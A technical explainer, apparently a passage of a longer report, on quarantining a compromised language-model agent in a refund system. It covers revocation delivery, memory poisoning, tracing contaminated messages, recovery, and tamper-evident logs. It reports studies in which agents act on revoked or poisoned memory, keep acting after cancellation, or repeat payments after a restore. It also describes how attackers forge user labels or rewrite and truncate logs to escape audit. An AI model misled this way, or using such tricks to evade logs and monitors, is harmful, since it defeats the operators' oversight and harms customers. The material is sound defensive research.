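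Without such an arrangement, companies can be slow to learn of a compromise, as a 2025 breach showed. Hundreds of companies had given Drift, Salesloft's sales chat agent, tokens to access their customer records in Salesforce. According to Okta, which sells identity software, attackers stole these tokens and used them from 8 August to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Drift's credentials were withdrawn on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, did not learn of the breach until 23 August.

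The copied data included 104 of Cloudflare's API tokens, which give programs access to its services. Withdrawing Drift's credentials wouldn't have cancelled these tokens, and Cloudflare couldn't cancel them in response to a breach it didn't know about. The retailer should therefore tell Supplier's company what Reader could access, as well as that Reader's credential is no longer valid.

The two companies also need to agree beforehand where to send an order, which key signs it, how soon Supplier's gate must confirm it, and what happens if no confirmation arrives. The retailer could hold any refund that relies on information from Supplier until Supplier's gate confirms that it is refusing Reader.

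### Six stages from decision to effect

"Revoked" can describe several different points in this process. Liu and colleagues distinguish six, numbered C0 to C5, which look like this in the refund cluster:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The retailer's credential service has recorded that it revoked Reader |
| C1 | The service has stored a signed order in its outgoing queue |
| C2 | A server at Supplier's company has acknowledged the order |
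| C3 | That server has checked the signature and stored the order |
| C4 | Every gate has blocked Reader and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a stated observation period |

A revocation counts as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages between C0 and C4 show progress, but a revocation order can pass all of them without blocking any messages.

The researchers ran their test on 16 rented cloud machines. Two receivers each served four gateways, which controlled access to a file store and a database. Keycloak sent a revocation to both receivers. A firewall rule blocked only one receiver's connections to its four gateways, so that receiver could still accept, store and acknowledge the revocation. A program then sent 225 calls that the gateways should have refused, and 112 still went through.

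The four isolated gateways accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect, creating 56 files and 56 database rows. The other four gateways refused all 113 of theirs. With the firewall rule removed, all eight gateways refused every call. The results were the same in all 30 rounds and on a second, separately built set of machines. The 49.78 per cent acceptance rate follows from how the researchers assigned the calls, so it doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in practice.

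That experiment replayed a fixed list of calls, but a language-model agent can react to a refusal by trying something else or giving up. The team therefore also tested an existing benchmark agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a model several generations old, and revoked its authority just after its first tool call. In 20 runs where the gateway had received the revocation order, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateway refused all of them. In 20 runs where only the receiver had the order, the agent made 344 more calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed a file or the database.

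The difference between 31 and 344 is partly due to the agent's behaviour, because it had more reason to continue when its calls succeeded. The agent completed only 4 of the 60 tasks in the whole experiment, so the 145 changes aren't a useful estimate of what a more capable agent would do. They do show that missing the last step of delivery can have real effects when an agent chooses its own actions.

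### Why acknowledgements cannot prove completion

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on stages C0 to C3 can reliably determine whether a revocation is complete. For example, suppose the retailer sends Supplier's company an order to block Reader, and the company's server stores and acknowledges it. If the server then passes the order to Supplier's gate, the gate blocks Reader. If the internal connection is down, the gate accepts Reader's next message.

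The retailer has the same evidence in both cases, so any rule that uses only this evidence must give the same answer in both. If the retailer follows a rule that treats the revocation as complete, it will be wrong in the second case, but otherwise it can never confirm the successful revocation in the first. More acknowledgements from the same server wouldn't help, because it would send them in both cases.

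The retailer needs either evidence from outside the server or a stronger assumption about the gate. No protocol can deliver a quarantine order to a gate that stays unreachable, but if Supplier's gate requires a recent heartbeat, the retailer can rely on a deadline instead of an acknowledgement.

Receipts from every gate still don't show what the gates accepted before they acted. The researchers built a monitor that combines the receipts with separate records from the file store and database, and tested it on eight scenarios, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating C3 as proof of completion produced false positives in the other seven scenarios, and treating C4 as proof did so in five. The monitor classified all eight correctly, though the researchers had written the scenarios themselves.

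The monitor also keeps a violation on record after a late receipt arrives. If Supplier's gate accepts Reader's message at second 70 and confirms the block at second 80, the operator can see that the block now works but that there is a message to investigate. The monitor covers only the gates on its list. If the operator forgot that the two Workers have their own gates, the monitor could report completion while those gates still accepted Reader's messages.

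### Work already queued or running

Blocking Reader's new messages doesn't stop jobs it has already scheduled. Suppose Reader scheduled a job at second 50 to write tracking results into Records at second 70. The scheduler has accepted the job and will run it whether or not Reader can still send messages.

The operator could ask the scheduler to cancel the job, but agent protocols generally treat cancellation as a request, so the scheduler may acknowledge it while the job keeps running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that actions from cancelled or timed-out work could still take effect in widely used agent frameworks.

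Zhu and Wang use two stronger measures together. A *cut* at the issuer ends the old authority, so nobody can use it to create new credentials or delegations. A *fence* is a rule at the point where an action becomes final, which here is Records' gate. Once it is in place, the gate refuses any write under Reader's old authority, however long ago Reader scheduled it.

They tested the difference with a separate program that scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. The attempt succeeded in both tests with cancellation alone and in the one test with a cut but no fence. It failed in both tests that combined a cut and a fence. The fence also held after a restart and against a program that had read the authority records before the cut. All 17 cases in the full set ran on a local machine, with harmless records in place of payments or outside services. The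 tests demonstrate the sequence of events but can't show how reliably a real payment provider would enforce a fence.

A cut and a fence can't take effect at the same moment in different systems. If the cut happens at second 60 and Records installs its fence at second 65, Records may accept a write from Reader at second 62. Zhu and Wang require a signed receipt for every such action, so the operator knows what got through. They also give each message between systems its own identifier and require exactly one final outcome for it: accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise the retailer and Supplier's company could both report empty queues while a message was in transit between them.

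The check returns one of three verdicts. The old authority is *quiescent* if every required fence is in place and the records account for every action and message. It is *not quiescent* if the check finds something still active. The verdict is *indeterminate* if evidence is missing. An unanswered query leaves the result indeterminate no matter how long the operator waits.

A job that has another source of authority may continue if it switches to that source in one indivisible step. This suits a shared job that Reviewer also authorised, but not one whose instructions came from a compromised Reader. A fence checks authority, not whether a claim is true, so a fence against Reader doesn't stop a refund that Supervisor orders because of Reader's false report.

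### The race against spread

While the order is on its way, Reader can still compromise its peers, and they can compromise others. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a formula for how many agents one compromised agent can be expected to compromise lastingly before it is stopped. For a single type of agent, it is

B = λ × τ × d × s × p.

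Here λ is the contact rate, τ is how long the compromised agent stays active, d is the probability that a message arrives, s is the probability that an arriving message misleads the recipient, and p is the probability that the effect lasts. The spread grows if B is above 1 and dies out if B is below 1.

Suppose Reader sends two messages a second for 60 seconds. If 90 per cent arrive, 10 per cent of those mislead the recipient and 10 per cent of those successes last, then

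B = 2 × 60 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.08.

If Reader is active for only 12 seconds, B falls to 0.22. Even then, some spread is likely across many such incidents. If each newly compromised agent also stays active for 12 seconds, an incident compromises about 0.28 further agents on average. The three probabilities used here are invented.

Active time includes the time before the operator acts and the time the order takes to reach the gates. If the operator issues the order at second 60 and delivery takes five seconds, B is 1.17. If the gates poll every 30 seconds, B can reach 1.62. Even instant delivery leaves B at 1.08, so faster delivery alone isn't enough in this example. To cut active time to 12 seconds with a five-second delivery, the operator would have to act at second 7, after only 14 messages.

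The operator can also reduce the other factors. Limiting Reader to 0.4 messages a second would lower B to 0.22 without relying on detection, even if Reader stayed active for the full 60 seconds. Preventing agents from changing their own startup instructions would reduce the probability that a compromise lasts.

A single average can hide spread between different kinds of agent. Matsuoka gives an invented example with networked agents and more isolated ones. Each compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises an average of 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. Neither group would sustain the spread alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But the groups keep reinfecting each other, and the combined growth factor, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the four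 averages, is 1.092. Because this is above 1, the compromise keeps spreading. With stronger isolation and faster removal, Matsuoka reduces the four averages to 0.35, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 respectively, and the growth factor to 0.381. Both kinds of agent therefore need a quick quarantine, even if one looks safe when measured alone.

The threshold at 1 assumes an early stage of spread, when plenty of uncompromised agents remain. It also assumes that conditions stay steady and that compromised agents of the same type act independently. The refund cluster fits these assumptions poorly. Reader has only seven peers, so it would soon run out of new ones to compromise. Repeated messages to the same peer aren't independent attempts either, because a model that ignored the first nine may well ignore the tenth. But if all the agents run on the same model, a message that misleads one may also mislead the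 rest.

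## Refusing the quarantined agent and removing what it already passed on

Once the quarantine order reaches Reviewer's gate, refusing Reader's messages there keeps the model from reading them, so their wording can't influence it. If the gate instead passed them on with a warning to ignore them, the decision would be left to the component the attacker is trying to mislead.

### What models do with revoked text

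The best evidence for refusing first comes from stored records, not messages. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems for agents: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. Many such systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it for later audits. The researchers stored an old policy that permitted a harmful action, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and the current policy that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question, gave an agent whatever the memory system returned, and had the agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran nine scenarios on nine models, ten times each.

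No system enforced revocation in every case. When the researchers entered both policies as plain text and left the system to detect the contradiction, mem0, langmem and cognee kept both and never marked the old one. Graphiti marked it in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six. However, Zep doesn't show the mark to the application, so the application can't filter on it.

The memory systems did better when the researchers entered the revocation explicitly, which Zep doesn't allow. Langmem and cognee deleted the old policy, and mem0 withheld it by default. Graphiti still returned it, as did mem0 with its filter switched off, and both ranked it above the current policy. In these two set-ups, agents acted unsafely in 699 of 1,620 trials. The models received only the text of the two policies, without the revocation mark, and the old policy usually sounded more absolute. The rate of unsafe actions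 ranged from 15 per cent for Grok-4-Fast to 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear link to capability. Several of the models tested are well behind current ones.

The researchers compared defences on the same trials:

| Defence | Where it acts | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | In the prompt | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | After the model decides | 18.1% |
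| Filter on records marked as revoked | Before the model reads | 0% |

The researchers gave the check on the chosen action the text of the revoked policies, which no real deployment would have. In a separate test with tools, agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left the figure at 62, while filtering the records reduced it to 8.

Shen and colleagues also had three agents share one Graphiti store. An executor did the task and noted its decision, a reviewer worked out which action the policy required, and a planner considered the next request. The executor acted unsafely in 354 of 810 runs, and in 341 of those the reviewer chose the unsafe action too. The reviewer never saw the executor's proposal, but its own query retrieved the same revoked policy. When the researchers filtered what all three agents read, none acted unsafely in 810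 runs. In the refund cluster, Reviewer is therefore a weak check on Supervisor if both rely on the same entries in Records.

Applying these results to a quarantined agent is an inference, because the revoked records were the owner's old policies, not text written by an attacker. Reader's reports should be easier to filter, since a gate can recognise them by their sender. But a false report may appear without a correct one that would make the model less likely to act on it. In the scenario most like an attack, agents followed a stored instruction to grant access in 115 of 180 trials.

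### Late messages, relays, summaries and awaited replies

Suppose Reader signs a message at second 59 and it arrives at second 61, just after Reviewer's gate has installed the block. The gate shouldn't use the signed time to decide whether to accept the message, because an attacker who has the key can put any time on a message. With a 300-second age limit, a gate that accepted everything dated before second 60 would keep accepting backdated messages until second 360, which is another 600 messages at Reader's usual rate.

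The gate should instead refuse any message it hadn't accepted when it installed the block. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this rule to actions, using a central record rather than the sender's timestamp to determine whether each action came before or after the revocation. If an agent repeats a request that the gate accepted before the revocation, the gate returns the original receipt and doesn't carry out the action again. The gate could let an agent retired for routine reasons finish its deliveries. But Reader has been compromised since second 0, so its message from second 59 is no safer than one from second 61.

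A healthy peer may also relay Reader's message. If Reviewer forwards the damage report to Payments at second 70, the outer signature is Reviewer's, and Reviewer's credential is valid. Payments' gate therefore has to check the author of every message that the new one contains or lists by hash. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), the attack always succeeded when false information came through a trusted tool and inherited the tool's trust rating. It never succeeded when the information kept its original source's low rating, but honest corrections from low-trust sources were then ignored too. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) carried a similar trust label from one agent to another and blocked the second agent's critical action, but this worked only for messages that passed through the software that attaches the labels.

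Payments' gate should send Reviewer the reason it refused the relay. It shouldn't count the refusal as evidence against Reviewer, because then Reader could get its peers quarantined by sending them reports to forward.

A summary that quotes Reader is harder to clean up, because ordinary code can't tell which sentences in the summary depend on the quotation. The gate should hold the whole summary and ask Reviewer to write a new one in a fresh context that doesn't contain Reader's report. Deleting only the quotation would leave in any conclusion that Reviewer drew from it.

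The software also has to record each text's author separately from the text. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examined coding agents that compress their history when their context fills up. Some of the programs running these agents turned the record of who said what into labels within the text. An attacker could then put a forged user label in a web page to make the page's words look like the user's. Four programs avoided the problem by keeping the speaker in a separate field.

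Finally, a peer may be waiting for Reader's answer. Suppose Reviewer asked at second 58 whether parcel 4420 had arrived. If the gate silently drops the reply, Reviewer waits until its request times out, and its model may then guess. The gate should immediately report that no answer is coming, so that Reviewer's software can record the parcel's arrival as unknown and Supervisor can ask someone else. A missing reply must not count as approval, and in Zhu and Wang's protocol too, a timeout never turns a request into permission.

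### Tracing four messages

Blocking Reader doesn't affect what its peers accepted before second 60. Because each signed message lists the hashes of the messages it builds on, an investigator can search for everything derived from Reader's output. Here are four messages about one claim:

| Second | Message | Hash begins | Builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reader to Reviewer: "Parcel 4417 arrived damaged" | 41d7 | 9c1e, Supervisor's request |
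| 20 | Reviewer to Supervisor: "The damage claim meets the policy" | a05b | 41d7 |
| 25 | Supplier to Supervisor: "The goods from 4417 came back" | 72ee | 5b30, Supervisor's query |
| 40 | Supervisor to Payments: "Refund £400 for 4417" | c3f8 | a05b and 72ee |

The hashes point from a message to its sources, so the search program first builds an index from each source to the messages that build on it. It then starts from Reader's report (41d7) and finds Reviewer's message (a05b), which leads to the refund order (c3f8). Supplier's message is clean because it doesn't build on Reader's report, even though it came later. Supervisor's original request is clean too, because contamination passes only from a source to what builds on it.

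The refund order has one contaminated source and one clean one. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a step if at least one of its direct sources is clean. This rule would keep the refund order because of Supplier's message, even though that message confirms only the return and not the damage. The paper acknowledges that the check is lenient. In its main test, 141 of the 143 stored memories that might have needed removal passed. For payments, it makes sense to require a clean source for every fact the order needs. If the policy requires both a return and damage, Payments should hold the order until someone has inspected the parcel. If Payments has already sent the £400, the retailer can use the trace only to identify which payment to try to recover.

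*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that contamination also spreads through shared memory, files and tool inputs, so searching only messages is too narrow. Each entry in Records therefore needs the hash of the message it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording each memory search, the entries it returned and what used them, which would show that a Worker had read Reader's entry.

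### Where the trace breaks

A model can restate what it has read without citing the source. After reading Reader's report, Reviewer might tell Supervisor that this courier often damages parcels. If that message doesn't list 41d7, the search stops there.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of tracking fails. It used 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks, and in half of them untrusted text influences a sensitive action. FIDES, an existing tracker that relies on labelled sources and known paths between tools, missed 92 of the 200 real cases and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint, the paper's own tracker, also compares the meaning of texts. It missed 13 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses were cases that depended on similarity of meaning, mostly after repeated paraphrasing.

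In the other three, the untrusted text changed what the agent did without appearing in the action. NeuroTaint looks for this influence by having a model judge whether the agent would have acted the same way without the suspect text. This is especially difficult when the influence causes the agent to omit an action. If Reader's report persuades Supervisor not to ask Supplier about a return, there is no message to find. Cai and colleagues designed the test themselves, and the agents in the main run used GPT-4.1 mini, so the miss rates may not carry over to current models.

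If ordinary code fills in the list of sources with everything in Reviewer's context, the search finds the remark about the courier, but it also flags every unrelated message that Reviewer wrote while Reader's report was still in its context. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same trade-off: models can lose labels when they rewrite text, but distrusting everything derived from an untrusted source could block much useful work. Starting a fresh context for each claim would help, because Reader's report on parcel 4417 could then cast suspicion only on messages about that claim.

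If there are no logs, hidden statistical marks in the text may show which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) recovered authorship this way, but agents have to add the marks as they write, and heavy rewriting gradually erases them.

Restated claims persist most when an agent stores them as its own conclusions. Shen and colleagues took 356 runs in which an agent had acted on a revoked policy and saved its decision as a new record. The filter that had previously stopped every unsafe action left 71.6 per cent of runs unsafe at the next step and 83.1 per cent two steps later, because it removed the old policy but treated the agent's decision as current. When the researchers let Graphiti process the decisions in its usual way, it stored only 43 of 358, and the filter left between 7.5 and 12.8 per cent of runs unsafe.

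These results are closer to Reader's case than the zero in the three-agent test. In that test, the filter was running before any agent acted, whereas Reader's peers had 60 seconds to store their own conclusions.

### Discarding everything or removing selectively

The simplest way to deal with missing links in the trace is to discard all work since the compromise began. Wang and colleagues compared wiping an agent's memory with selective repair in 150 cases where a faulty memory had caused a wrong answer. Their repair method deletes the faulty memories, traces what depended on them, and has the agent redo some of the affected steps.

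| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Corrected failures that recurred | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Remove selectively and redo only what the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Remove selectively and redo nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

To measure recurrence, the researchers asked the last question again with the repaired memory. Redoing nearly everything prevented most recurrences but took about four times as many model calls. In all three methods, the researchers told the system which memories were faulty, but a real operator may not know this. They ran the cases only once, on GPT-4o.

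Cleanup works less well when agents do it themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then asked the agents to repair their memory. On average, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3 per cent of cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5 per cent. They did both in 56.1 per cent, with rates from 21 to 93 per cent depending on the combination. An operator who checks only that the malicious entry is gone would miss the loss of good memories.

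In a recovery test with 30 poisoned memories, *memorywire* (2026) found that no automatic method short of wiping the memory could remove a malicious instruction from an otherwise true record. It sets such records aside for a person to review. Scanning for suspicious wording scored almost as badly as doing nothing, because the false facts sounded plausible.

Redoing affected work can also be better than just cutting agents off. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the earliest contaminated step and has the affected agents redo what followed. In groups that passed messages along a chain, attacks succeeded 25 to 52 per cent of the time without a defence, depending on the test. They succeeded 6 to 16 per cent of the time with PropGuard, and 11 to 27 per cent with G-Safeguard, which cuts suspected agents' outgoing links. The two systems also detect attacks differently, so redoing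 the work may not explain the whole gap.

In the refund cluster, discarding everything from second 0 to second 60 would lose a minute of work but also remove claims that the trace missed. If Reader had been compromised for three weeks, discarding everything would lose thousands of good case entries, and selective removal would be worth the risk of missing some bad ones. Even then, the retailer should discard any entry that could trigger a payment unless it can establish where the entry came from.

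### Recovery in order

The order of the recovery steps matters, because each one can undo another if the operator takes it too soon.

1. **Freeze the state.** Stop writes to Records, save copies of Reader's memory and of Records for the investigation, and withdraw everything that the trace links to Reader.
2. **Replace exposed secrets.** Cancel every password, token and key that Reader could read, including any that peers sent it. If the operator restores the system first, an attacker who still has those secrets can get straight back in.
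3. **Restore memory.** Use a copy from before second 0, when the compromise began, and not from just before the order at second 60. If the start is uncertain, use an older copy.
4. **Issue a new identity.** Start a new Reader with a new name, key and credential, and leave the old ones blocked.
5. **Readmit it at a lower trust level.**

Withdrawing everything derived from Reader before repairing any of it keeps peers from using contaminated entries during repairs. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems that don't do this. Deleting, correcting or replacing a source left between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected items available to agents. MemoRepair withdraws all affected items first and returns each one only after a replacement has passed validation and everything it depends on has been repaired. No affected item stays available, but this result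 follows from the design and requires a complete record of which items were derived from which.

Many withdrawn items are never replaced. MemoRepair produced valid replacements for 45.1 per cent of the items it considered repairable in a benchmark where the researchers supplied a corrected source, but only 5.1 per cent in another where they deleted the source. A false damage report resembles a deleted source until someone inspects the parcel and can supply a correct report.

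### Payments and approvals after a restore

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo what it has already done elsewhere. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money at a simulated bank, then crashed the agent. Its software restored it to a point before the transfer, so it paid again. It gave the second payment a new reference number, so the bank didn't recognise the duplicate. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers also reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would happen only once.

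If the retailer restores Supervisor to a point before second 0, Supervisor may order refunds that Payments has already sent. Payments' gate should therefore keep its own list of completed refunds outside the restored memory. It should identify each refund by claim number, because the model may generate a new reference each time.

Single-use approvals can return in the same way. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a restored agent still had an approval it had already used to delete one customer's data, and it tried to use the approval again for another customer. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted both attempts, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused every attempt. The restore also has to leave out the gates' lists of blocked agents, because a copy from before second 0 contains no block on Reader and would readmit the compromised agent.

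### Copies and forks that bring authority back

A restored copy of Reader can regain its authority even if every gate keeps its list. Suppose someone starts a second Reader from a saved copy and gives it a new name and key, along with the old Reader's permissions. The gates have blocked only reader-7f3a, so they accept the copy. Zhu and Wang address this by recording each agent's ancestry. In their protocol, a *generation* is one authorised lifetime of an agent. Each generation g carries a set of markers,

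A(g) = A(parent of g) ∪ {marker of g},

so it has its own marker and those of all its ancestors. A central record keeps the set of revoked markers, called Cut, and never removes any. The gate accepts a new action from g only if A(g) ∩ Cut is empty.

If the retailer revokes reader-7f3a, its marker goes into Cut. A copy, reader-b902, that inherits its authority from reader-7f3a carries that marker as well as its own, so every gate refuses it. Gates also refuse a copy of reader-b902, even one that was offline during the revocation, because they check its markers the next time it tries to act. A restored version can't use the permissions of the version it was copied from, even if the software is identical. It gets a new generation number and needs new approval.

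Forking an agent can also multiply a limited permission. If two copies replace an agent that may spend 100 units, and each has the same permission, they can spend 200 between them. Zhu and Wang divide the original's unspent units among the copies and stop the original in the same indivisible step. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave the original and its copies active together.

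Zhu and Wang prove that revoked authority can't return under their protocol if every protected action passes through a gate and the ancestry records are complete. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can reach the payment system without passing a gate. Their implementation made the intended decision in all 32 test cases, through each of two interfaces. The implementation doesn't verify public-key signatures, so a real deployment would have to add that check.

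### Readmitting Reader

The replacement Reader can't inherit the old one's permissions, so it needs a new grant. Zhu and Wang require whoever issues the grant or certifies the evidence to be independent of whoever proposes the agent. Reader therefore can't be readmitted on its own report that it is clean, or on a report from a Worker that the same attacker controls. The new grant can also be narrower than the old one.

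A new key doesn't make the model harder to mislead, so the retailer has to block the malicious web page first and test the new Reader on similar pages. For the first few weeks, the gates could let Reader send reports only to Reviewer, limit how many it sends, and require a second source before any refund relies on them.

Reviewer and any other peer that read the old reports should restart with a clean context. They can keep their keys if the attacker could only mislead their models and never reached the keys or the software that uses them.

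## Keeping a record of messages that no agent can quietly alter

The operator needs records that the attacker hasn't changed, whether to trace Reader's report to a refund or to choose a restore point from before second 0. Even a perfect log can't by itself stop Payments from sending £400 to a thief. It can only help the retailer work out which agents were involved, find the other messages to check, and prove later what happened. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel concede in *PeerReview* (2007) that records alone are not enough where nobody can undo the fault, as when a cash machine pays out.

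### What an attacker has to recompute

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it,

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ∥ entry k),

where h₀ is a fixed public value. Here is a shortened log of one claim, without Supplier's part:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer claims that parcel 4417 was damaged | h₁ = H(h₀ ∥ entry 1) |
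| 2 | Supervisor asks Reader to check the courier's page | h₂ = H(h₁ ∥ entry 2) |
| 3 | Reader reports "Parcel 4417 arrived damaged" | h₃ = H(h₂ ∥ entry 3) |
| 4 | Reviewer finds that the claim meets the policy | h₄ = H(h₃ ∥ entry 4) |
| 5 | Supervisor orders a £400 refund | h₅ = H(h₄ ∥ entry 5) |

Suppose an attacker who can write to the log changes entry 3 to "arrived intact", so that Reviewer seems to have invented the damage. The stored h₃ no longer matches the entry. If the attacker replaces h₃, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because h₄ covers h₃. Replacing h₄ and h₅ as well makes the whole chain consistent again, so the attacker has to recompute only three hashes. An ordinary computer could recompute a chain of a million entries in seconds.

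An unsigned hash chain reveals accidental damage and careless edits, but not a full rewrite by an attacker who can replace every entry. Deleting the newest entries is even easier because the attacker does not have to recompute any hashes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) and *aiAuthZ* (2026) both describe programs that recompute a chain from its fixed start and report the first mismatch. A full rewrite leaves no mismatch, so *aiAuthZ* also gives operators the latest hash to store elsewhere.

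The agents' signatures make this change harder, because Reviewer's signed message lists the hash of Reader's original report and the attacker doesn't have Reviewer's key. But the attacker could still delete entries 3, 4 and 5.

### Checkpoints outside the log

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the number of entries in the log and its latest hash. It helps only if someone outside the attacker's reach has a copy. If Supplier's company holds a checkpoint with h₅, the retailer can't present a changed or shortened version of the first five entries without the company noticing. An attacker who steals the log's signing key can sign a checkpoint for a false history, but two signed checkpoints with different hashes for the first five entries prove that something is wrong with the log.

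An attacker could still rewrite entries made since the last outside checkpoint without being detected. If each of the eight agents sends two messages a second and the log sends out a checkpoint every minute, that is up to 960 entries. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk settings. For the refund cluster, that would mean a checkpoint before each payment leaves.

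An older technique, which *VCT* (2026) traces to Schneier and Kelsey, combines a hash chain with a key that keeps changing. If the logging machine destroys each old key, an attacker who takes over the machine can't forge entries from before the takeover, though everything the machine writes afterwards is suspect.

### Short proofs from a hash tree

Suppose Supplier's company wants proof that Reader's report is in the log. With a chain, the retailer has to supply all the later entries, or at least their hashes, so that the company can recompute the latest value. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes the proof much shorter. The log's software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until only one value, the root, remains. The signed checkpoint contains this root.

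For five entries whose own hashes are L₁ to L₅, the root is

H(H(H(L₁ ∥ L₂) ∥ H(L₃ ∥ L₄)) ∥ L₅).

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the retailer sends the entry and three hashes: L₄, H(L₁ ∥ L₂) and L₅. The company computes L₃ from the entry, combines it with the three hashes in order, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. The retailer doesn't have to reveal the other four entries.

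According to Ghosh, such a proof contains log₂ n hashes, rounded up, for a log with n entries. A million entries need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The refund cluster would log a million entries in about 17 hours, and each further doubling of the log would add one hash to the proof.

The tree can also prove that the log has only grown. Suppose the company kept the root from when the log had four entries, R₄ = H(H(L₁ ∥ L₂) ∥ H(L₃ ∥ L₄)). After a fifth entry is added, the root is H(R₄ ∥ L₅), so the retailer only has to send L₅. If anyone has since changed entry 3, hashing the company's copy of R₄ with L₅ won't produce the new root.

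A log can use both chains and trees. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) chains individual events, builds a tree over each batch, and chains the batches so that a missing one leaves a gap. It publishes only 32 bytes per batch to a public blockchain.

### Four faults and what exposes them

| Fault | What exposes it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | An outside checkpoint that covers the entry | A chain that the attacker can recompute |
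| Deleting an entry | An outside checkpoint, which also gives the number of entries | A chain that the attacker can recompute or cut short |
| Never recording a message | A second record with a different writer | Any check of the log alone |
| Showing different histories to different parties | Witnesses, or parties that compare their checkpoints | Proofs that are consistent within each history |

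The third fault is the hardest to fix with cryptography. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no check of a log can show it is complete if the audited party is its only writer. Suppose Reader's own software keeps the log. Reader could send 119 messages and record them all, or send 120 and leave out the last. The log would be identical in both cases, with every signature, hash and checkpoint valid, so no check of the log alone could tell them apart.

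The remedy is a record that Reader doesn't control, such as a log that each recipient's gate keeps of incoming messages. Checking this record and Reader's own log against each other shows which messages Reader left out and which it invented. Zhao gives a constructed example in which an agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, while the mail gateway lists four. The comparison doesn't settle who sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account.

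Few agents have such a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks, and in all of them, only the software that runs the agent wrote the record. When people and language models read these records, the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. Zhao reports that, in the same work, a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

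A signed promise can make some omissions provable. In Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' certificates, a log that receives a certificate signs a promise to include it, usually within 24 hours. If the certificate is still missing after the deadline, the promise is evidence against the log. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) analysed the system with an automated prover. The basic version can hold wrongdoers to account only if the log is honest. Checking the promises against the log removes the need for that assumption, but having the parties compare checkpoints doesn't, because the checkpoints all agree if an entry is missing from everyone's view.

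Comparing checkpoints exposes the fourth fault. The retailer could show Supplier's company a log in which Reader's quarantine began at second 60 and show an insurer one in which it began at second 20. Each log grows properly, so neither party sees anything wrong until they compare checkpoints. *Fortress* (2026) notes that if parties compare them only in chance conversations, detection depends on who happens to talk to whom, and the exchanges can reveal who is in contact.

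Witnesses do this comparison routinely. Ghosh describes a witness as a party that countersigns a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every checkpoint the witness has seen before. The witness doesn't need to read the entries. If a party accepts a checkpoint only once q of n witnesses have signed it, any two accepted checkpoints share at least 2q − n witnesses. An honest witness won't sign two checkpoints that conflict, so two conflicting histories can't both be accepted if 2q − n is greater than the number of dishonest witnesses. With four witnesses, one of them dishonest, three signatures are enough.

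### How PeerReview lets agents check each other

In PeerReview, no central service keeps the log. Each computer, or node, keeps its own chained log of everything it sends and receives, and other nodes act as its witnesses. In the refund cluster, a message from Reader to Reviewer would work like this:

1. Reader adds the message to its log and attaches a signed statement of the entry's number and hash. This commits Reader to its whole log up to that point.
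2. Reviewer logs the message and returns a signed acknowledgement with the same information about its own log.
3. Both pass the signed statements they receive to the sender's witnesses.
4. Reader's witnesses regularly request the log entries between the earliest and latest statements. If Reader keeps two versions of its log, no single version can match all the statements.
5. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of Reader's program and compare its outputs with those in the log. Any difference proves a fault.

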